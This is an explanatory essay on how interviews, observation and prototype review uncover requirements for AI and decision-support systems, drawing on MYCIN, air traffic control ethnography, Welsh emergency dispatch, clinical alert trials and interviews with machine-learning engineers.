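The evidence that newer versions have the same problems is less clear than members of Bean's team suggest in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. According to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*, researchers sent 960 queries based on 60 written cases to OpenAI's health chatbot and found worrying errors in its advice on how urgently to seek care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly replicated that test on newer general models, compared its exam-style format with messages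 written as a patient might write them, and argues that the exam-style format produced some of the failures. Both studies used prepared text, so neither can show how real users would fare with the newer models.

People with even some medical training may benefit much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 students worked on written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge whether an answer makes sense. The cases were also harder than the everyday ones in the British study, so a model could help more.

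A chatbot that interviews patients has also been tested in a real clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

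A much larger experiment could show whether Bean's result holds elsewhere. AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists a trial with 6,360 participants that finished in July 2025. The trial compared people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using an ordinary search engine. The results do not appear to have been published yet.

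## How interviews and field observation produce requirements

People who described symptoms to a chatbot often left out important details because they did not know which ones mattered. Experts can do the same when they describe their work to an AI system's designers. The designers turn that description into a specification and may discover the gaps only when someone tries to use the system.

Experts omit some of what they know because it is tacit, meaning they use it without being able to put all of it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "We can know more than we can tell." *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the control room that sends critical-care teams to emergencies across Wales. If a baby is crying in the background of a call about a choking child, a clinician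 who is unsure will immediately ask whether that baby is the patient, presumably because a child who can cry can breathe. A specification for a dispatch tool would probably list age and symptoms, but few people would think to include background noise.

Experts may also forget exceptions until one occurs. The cooling-plant managers could spot a bad setting at once but could not list all the bad settings in advance.

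Official documents don't fill these gaps, because people's work differs from what the documents describe. Welsh ambulance dispatchers adapt their advice to what they know each crew can do, since crews' skills and equipment often differ from the records. Safety researchers call the written version "work-as-documented" and what people really do "work-as-done".

### From MYCIN to air traffic control

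Builders of expert systems ran into this problem in the 1970s. An expert system applies rules that its builders collect from specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. One of its rules was that if a bacterium was gram-negative (a staining test result), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there was evidence of strength 0.6 that it was *Bacteroides*.

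MYCIN did well in tests. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues asked eight outside specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them which ones came from the program. The specialists found MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time. The rates for treatments chosen by five members of Stanford's medical faculty ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

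MYCIN never went into routine clinical use. Doctors had to type answers to a long series of questions, which could take half an hour, and the program was not connected to the hospital's records. MYCIN's evaluation had compared only the final recommendations, so it could not reveal either problem.

Collecting the rules was slow too. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of Stanford's work on expert systems, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. His colleague Randall Davis built a program called TEIRESIAS to help. When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, TEIRESIAS showed the expert the chain of rules behind it. The expert then looked for the wrong or missing rule, which is easier than reciting everything one knows.

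At Xerox, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied why people had trouble following a machine's instructions. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she describes filming pairs of first-time users as they tried to make copies on a machine with a computerised help system. Working in pairs made them talk about what they were doing. The help system assumed that users were following a plan and inferred their progress from events such as a button press or an opened cover. It could not detect their conversation or puzzled looks. When users made a mistake that produced the expected signal, the machine displayed the next instruction, and they continued without knowing that anything was wrong.

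Suchman's work encouraged computer scientists to use ethnography, the anthropologists' method of closely studying a group's everyday life. One of the best-known projects took place in London's air traffic control centre, where controllers used a paper strip for each flight. They arranged the strips in racks, wrote on them and pushed one out of line to draw attention to it. Bentley, Hughes and colleagues, a team of sociologists and computer scientists at Lancaster University, reported in *Ethnographically-Informed Systems Design for Air Traffic Control* (1992) that placing each strip by hand made controllers look at the flight and notice possible conflicts. Automatic sorting, which had looked like an obvious improvement, would have removed that step.

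Ian Sommerville, a member of the Lancaster team, gives another example in his textbook *Software Engineering*. Procedures require controllers to keep on an alarm that warns of aircraft on intersecting paths. Controllers may switch it off anyway, because they already plan to move those aircraft apart and the alarm distracts them. A designer who read only the procedures would assume the alarm was always on.

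Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who spent years observing AI laboratories, blamed the builders for part of the bottleneck. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she argued that they treated knowledge as something stored in an expert's head that could be extracted. They often interviewed only one expert and mistook that person's account of the work for the work itself. Forsythe later studied a computer system meant to explain migraine to patients. Fieldwork showed that many patients secretly feared they had a brain tumour. The system didn't address this fear because its content reflected what doctors thought patients should know.

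### Five ways to study the work

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Goals, worries, memorable incidents and the usual order of work | Habits people no longer notice, exceptions they don't recall | About an hour per person, plus analysis |
| Think-aloud on real cases | Which information people use, and when | Interruptions, teamwork and decisions too fast to describe | Experts' time and realistic cases |
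| Observation of shifts | Interruptions, workarounds and information passed between colleagues | Reasons for actions, and rare events | Weeks of a researcher's time, and permission to watch |
| Joining the work | Physical effort and difficulties that insiders take for granted | Conditions at other sites | Training, travel and sometimes danger |
| Review of early outputs | Missing constraints and unusable recommendations | Problems the prototype never produces | A working prototype and repeated sessions with experts |

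An interviewer usually starts by asking people in different roles to describe a recent case from beginning to end, then asks what would have changed their decision. Specific questions help uncover exceptions. For *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025), researchers recruited British railway staff through the train drivers' union and asked them about the strangest item they knew of being found on a track. Designers of self-driving trains need such answers, which no timetable or rulebook would supply. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier experiments and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. That finding is about gathering information, which does not guarantee that people will use the resulting system.

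Interviews are more reliable when people can show what they mean. The study behind the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) included video interviews with 15 operators of the particle accelerators at Fermilab in the United States. Most could share their screens to demonstrate how they worked and what got in their way.

In a think-aloud session, a practitioner works through a case while saying what they are looking at and why. The researcher avoids helping and saves most questions for the end. Mann, Hess and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adaptive design of a clinical decision support tool* to test software that estimates whether a patient with a sore throat or cough has a bacterial infection. Twelve clinicians worked through simulated cases. Volunteers then used the tool with a simulated patient, and three clinicians tried it in six real appointments.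 One user had not noticed the risk score because it was too far to the right, so the team moved the alert to the left. Think-aloud sessions are good at revealing this sort of problem, but talking can change how people work, and the sessions lack the interruptions of real work, such as phone calls.

Observation records the interruptions. Wilson and colleagues spent more than 50 hours in and around the Welsh control room, and about another 50 in meetings and discussions, before they decided what to count. They then recorded 22 hours of work with pen and paper, using codes that they revised as they went. The two dispatchers spoke to each other or to someone else about once every two minutes. Much of this talk was updates that nobody had asked for, because each dispatcher could hear one side of the other's phone calls and knew what would be useful. On shifts when the two worked from different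 places, they had to tell each other about those calls.

Observing only one shift would have given the wrong impression of how often dispatchers volunteer updates. In the busiest hour of one shift, the dispatchers gave 14 updates in answer to a question and 4 without being asked. In the busiest hour of another, they gave 2 in answer to a question and 20 without being asked, even though one of the two dispatchers was the same person.

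People may also behave differently when someone is watching. In *Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver* (2024), researchers rode with train drivers and their managers to learn which sights, sounds and other sensations a remote driver would need. Drivers have good reason to follow the rulebook when their managers are present, so the study is probably better evidence of what they perceive than of any shortcuts they take.

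Researchers who join the work experience its demands themselves. The PAWS team got the idea for a map of walkable routes after making steep climbs on patrol. The clinicians in the Welsh control room also know the work firsthand. They spend most of their shifts treating patients in the field, so they know how a poor dispatch decision affects the team that has to carry it out. Joining is harder where the work requires a licence or years of training, so a researcher may have to settle for attending training days and shift handovers.

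Reviewing early outputs works on the same principle as TEIRESIAS. The team shows practitioners what a prototype recommends in cases they know, asks what is wrong, changes the system and repeats. The effort required depends on how much material an expert has to review. Wilson and colleagues think dispatchers could check a few suggestions per shift about which calls to open, because each concerns a single line of text. Checking suggestions about where to send a team would mean going through recordings and radio messages, which they consider impractical.

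### From a dispatcher's remark to a reward

The Welsh control room shows how a finding can become part of a system's design. A clinician and an allocator monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send a critical-care team to about 15. They first decide which calls to open, then which to investigate by listening in or phoning the scene, and finally whether to send a team.

Suppose that someone wanted to train a reinforcement-learning system to make the last decision, and a dispatcher said this during an observation:

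"The nearest team's down as busy, but they'll be clear in ten minutes, so I'd hold off. If I send the other lot and there's no ambulance to take over, I've got nobody left. And only one helicopter can fly after dark."

The remark is invented, but Wilson and colleagues found dispatchers dealing with every situation in it. It would change the design in four ways.

The first sentence adds a state variable, the expected time until each team is free. A designer working from the existing databases would include only whether a team is busy now. Dispatchers keep the better estimate in their heads, so they would have to type it in and update it whenever it changed. Wilson and colleagues warn that entering such information would distract from clinical decisions. The designer therefore has to weigh the variable's value against the work of collecting it.

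The same sentence also shows that the system must be able to wait and reconsider in ten minutes, as well as send a team or leave the case to the ordinary ambulance service.

The limit on night flying is a constraint, which means the system should never propose a helicopter at night if it cannot fly in the dark, however urgent the call. The pilot also has the final say on flying conditions, so the system can only request a flight, even when the constraint permits it.

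The worry about having nobody left belongs in the reward. Let $p$ be the chance that the patient needs critical care, $h$ the number of hours the team will be away, and $\lambda$ the number of other suitable calls per hour that only this team could answer. If every patient who needs the team benefits equally, the reward for sending it is

$$r = p - \lambda h$$

and the reward for not sending it is zero. Fifteen dispatches a day, spread evenly over 24 hours and four bases, give $\lambda = 15/(24 \times 4) \approx 0.16$. A two-hour job is then worth taking if $p$ is above 31%. If the team has to wait for an ambulance to relieve it and is away for four hours, $p$ has to be above 63%. A patient with a 50% chance of needing critical care would get a team on the first day but not on the second.

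These thresholds are too high for real use because another team can often cover. Someone with clinical responsibility would also have to approve the trade-off between a known patient and a possible one. But the calculation matches Wilson and colleagues' observation that dispatchers have no fixed threshold and protect their teams more carefully when ambulances are scarce.

Without the fieldwork, a designer might have chosen a simpler reward, such as one point whenever a team gives critical care after arriving. Hospital and ambulance records contain this information, but it is a poor measure of whether sending the team was the right decision. Sending a team to a patient who dies before it can intervene would count as a bad decision, as would sending one to a patient who needed close monitoring on the way to hospital but no procedure. The records also make it difficult to find patients who should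 have had a team and didn't get one.

Wilson and colleagues eventually chose not to automate the dispatch decision because staff objected to ready-made suggestions and much of the information existed only in people's heads or on paper. Instead, they decided to support the first decision with a simple score beside each call. The list can hold 250 calls at busy times, with fewer than 50 visible at once, so dispatchers easily lose their place after an interruption. An earlier aid for that first decision failed because call-takers, who could flag suitable cases, flagged too many of the wrong ones and missed others. No published trial yet shows whether the new score works better.

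### What builders and operators report

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. The engineers built and maintained AI systems in fields that included self-driving cars, banking and advertising. They described constant manual work during deployment, which the researchers had expected to need less human supervision than the earlier stages of a project.

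Many of the engineers' organisations release a new model in stages, to a few users first and then to more, and an engineer reviews the results before each step. Successful teams judge a model by a measure the business already uses, such as the share of visitors who subscribe, because a more accurate model does not always improve that measure. Once a model is running, engineers may not learn for weeks whether its predictions were right.

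When something goes wrong, engineers often add a hand-written rule because retraining the model would take too long. One engineer's program failed to recognise some spellings of the Egyptian president's name, so the engineer added a rule that looked for similar strings. At another company, fixed rules reserved computing resources for hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Such rules are requirements that the original specification lacked. They also accumulate, and engineers hesitate to remove old ones because nobody knows what else might break.

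Engineers try out many versions of a machine-learning model and intend to deploy only the best. Some people claim that 90% of models never reach production, but Shankar and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to treat this figure as a sign of failure.

*"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States who worked in areas such as health and conservation. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early data problem causes growing trouble later. Common causes included equipment that behaved differently outside controlled conditions and a lack of expertise in the field the system was meant for. The practitioners often discovered the damage only after deployment, and they had little incentive to prevent it because employers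 and journals rewarded work on models more than work on data.

An oil-industry project shows how that expertise can prevent such trouble. JPT's *From Machine Learning Research to Impactful Solutions in Oil and Gas* describes a team that wanted to predict rock porosity during drilling. The team's specialists knew that drillers sometimes adjust their speed to meet a deadline, so the drilling data partly reflect the schedule rather than the rock. The team therefore started with measurements of gas from the well and added the drilling data only after cleaning them. The system went into operation. This is an insider's account with no comparison project, but the distortion would have been hard to find from the numbers alone.

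In railway control, how advice reaches people has been as much of a problem as the advice itself. DB InfraGO, which runs Germany's rail network, is testing a system that recommends which train should go first or change track. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, explain that the recommendations appear in a separate window. A dispatcher has to read one, find the trains in the main control system and then phone the person who sets the signals. As a result, recommendations go unused, especially when many trains are in conflict, which is when the dispatcher is under the most stress and the company most wants the system to help. DB InfraGO now plans to show recommendations in the main control system, where a dispatcher could accept one and forward it without a phone call.

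Some of the same project's requirements were in official documents, such as the rule that DB InfraGO may not discriminate between train companies. The company ruled out making decisions by machine learning alone, partly because it would struggle to explain them, and chose mathematical optimisation instead. It uses a small learned component only to speed up the calculation.

Electricity grids are at an earlier stage. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) identifies GridOptions as the first AI-based decision support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It also notes that grid operators still rely heavily on manual exploration and simulations guided by experience.

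### Does field research prevent failure?

Case reports provide plausible support for field research, but most describe a problem that somebody found and fixed, so they can't show how often a team would have succeeded without field research.

A Colorado study comes closest to a direct test. In *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 28 clinics to one of two alerts that reminded doctors to prescribe beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, to certain patients with heart failure. One alert followed the software vendor's standard design. The researchers developed the other with clinicians and patients, then tested it with clinicians before release.

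| | Standard alert | Alert designed with users |
|---|---|---|
| Times the alert appeared | 59 | 106 |
| Alerts "adopted" | 29% | 62% |
| Alerts followed by a prescription | 0% | 14% |

The adoption figures exaggerate the difference. Trinkley and colleagues counted an alert as adopted if the clinician did anything other than dismiss it outright. Only the standard alert had a dismiss button, and the easiest way to close the new one was to click "accept", which prepared an order for the drug. Two clinicians ordered it by mistake, but the researchers left those cases out of the results.

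The prescriptions are better evidence, but there were only 15. None followed the 59 standard alerts, but the true rate for those alerts could be as high as about 3/59, or 5%. The statistical test treated every alert as independent, although the researchers randomised whole clinics and some patients triggered several alerts. They also stopped the trial early because the standard alert had changed nothing. The new alert differed in many ways, including a button for ordering the drug directly, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from talking to users, and neither alert used a learned model.

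The infection tool that Mann and colleagues tested thoroughly did much worse. Clinicians had completed an earlier version, developed with similar methods, in 68% of cases. Six months after the new version's release, they completed it in 17% of cases in one health system and 5% in the other. The researchers then interviewed more than 75 staff at 14 clinics and made further changes. After a year, use had fallen to 14% and 4%.

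In interviews, clinicians gave several reasons for the low use. Some had never had training, others said the tool appeared too early in the appointment, and some had learned its criteria and no longer needed it, which might count as a success. The earlier research may also have contributed, because clinicians had asked for alerts that did not interrupt them and the team had provided alerts that were easy to ignore. Both versions of the tool involved user research, which shows that a team can do such research carefully and still fail.

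The broader literature on software is also mixed. *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) examined 87 studies. Its abstract counts 52 with positive results, 12 negative and 23 uncertain, while the main text gives 59, 7 and 21. Most were positive by either count, but 46 of the studies were surveys and only 11 were experiments. A survey may show that successful projects involved users more, but well-run projects are likely to do many other things well too, which could also explain their success.

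*The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (He and King, 2008) combined the results of 82 studies and found that participation was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It improved people's attitudes and behaviour towards a system more than their productivity, so taking part may make people like a system more without making the system much better.

No published trial appears to have compared AI systems built with and without field research. Such a trial would be expensive, because each project would count as a single observation. Even if field research cut the failure rate from 50% to 25%, researchers would need about 58 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

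### Small samples, new tools and old habits

Critics of interview studies often point to their size. Shankar and colleagues say that the main themes had emerged by their sixteenth interview and that the last two confirmed them. This is reasonable for common problems. If a problem affects a share $q$ of engineers, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen people has it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

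With 18 interviews, the chance of hearing about a problem at least once is 85% if it affects one engineer in ten, but only 30% if it affects one in fifty. These figures assume that everyone affected mentions the problem. Rare problems matter a lot when the system controls trains or ambulances, so a safety team can't stop looking just because interviews have become repetitive. Small samples also give imprecise estimates of how common a problem is. If 9 of 18 randomly chosen engineers report a problem, the true share could be from about 26% to 74%.

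People also cannot easily judge a tool that does not exist yet. The Welsh dispatchers imagined that an algorithm's explanations would be long-winded and hard to question, whereas a colleague could justify a decision in a few words. They also doubted that software could ask useful questions during a live call. They were objecting to software they had only imagined, and newer language models may do better. Mann and colleagues found that positive reactions are no more reliable. A prototype gives people something real to react to, and their reactions are more informative if they use it during ordinary work.

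Field research can also preserve poor practice. A designer who copies everything experienced staff do will copy their mistakes, and a system trained to agree with them has little chance of doing better. BCOOLER saved energy partly by choosing water temperatures that the old controller never used. But the air traffic controllers' habit of sorting strips by hand looked inefficient and was useful. Observation alone doesn't show which practices are worth keeping, so the researcher has to ask what would go wrong if people stopped and, where it is safe, have them stop. Lademann and colleagues also warn that operators may be less willing to accept even a well-performing controller if it runs the plant in unfamiliar ways.

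A newer objection is that general-purpose models may have made it easier to try a system than to specify it. A team can give a language model a short instruction and have a prototype the same day. Penda Health learned much of what its clinicians needed by trying AI Consult, seeing how people responded, and changing the timing and number of its alerts.

This means reviewing early outputs takes much less effort, and for a low-risk task it may be the best place to start. Somebody still has to recognise a bad output, though. One engineer in Shankar and colleagues' study worked on a customer-service chatbot that might tell people a business opened at nine without having any information about its hours. The team blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. They could find that problem by pretending to be customers. But a team testing a dispatch system from an office could not discover that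 an ambulance crew lacks the equipment listed in its record, because only people who work with the crew know that.
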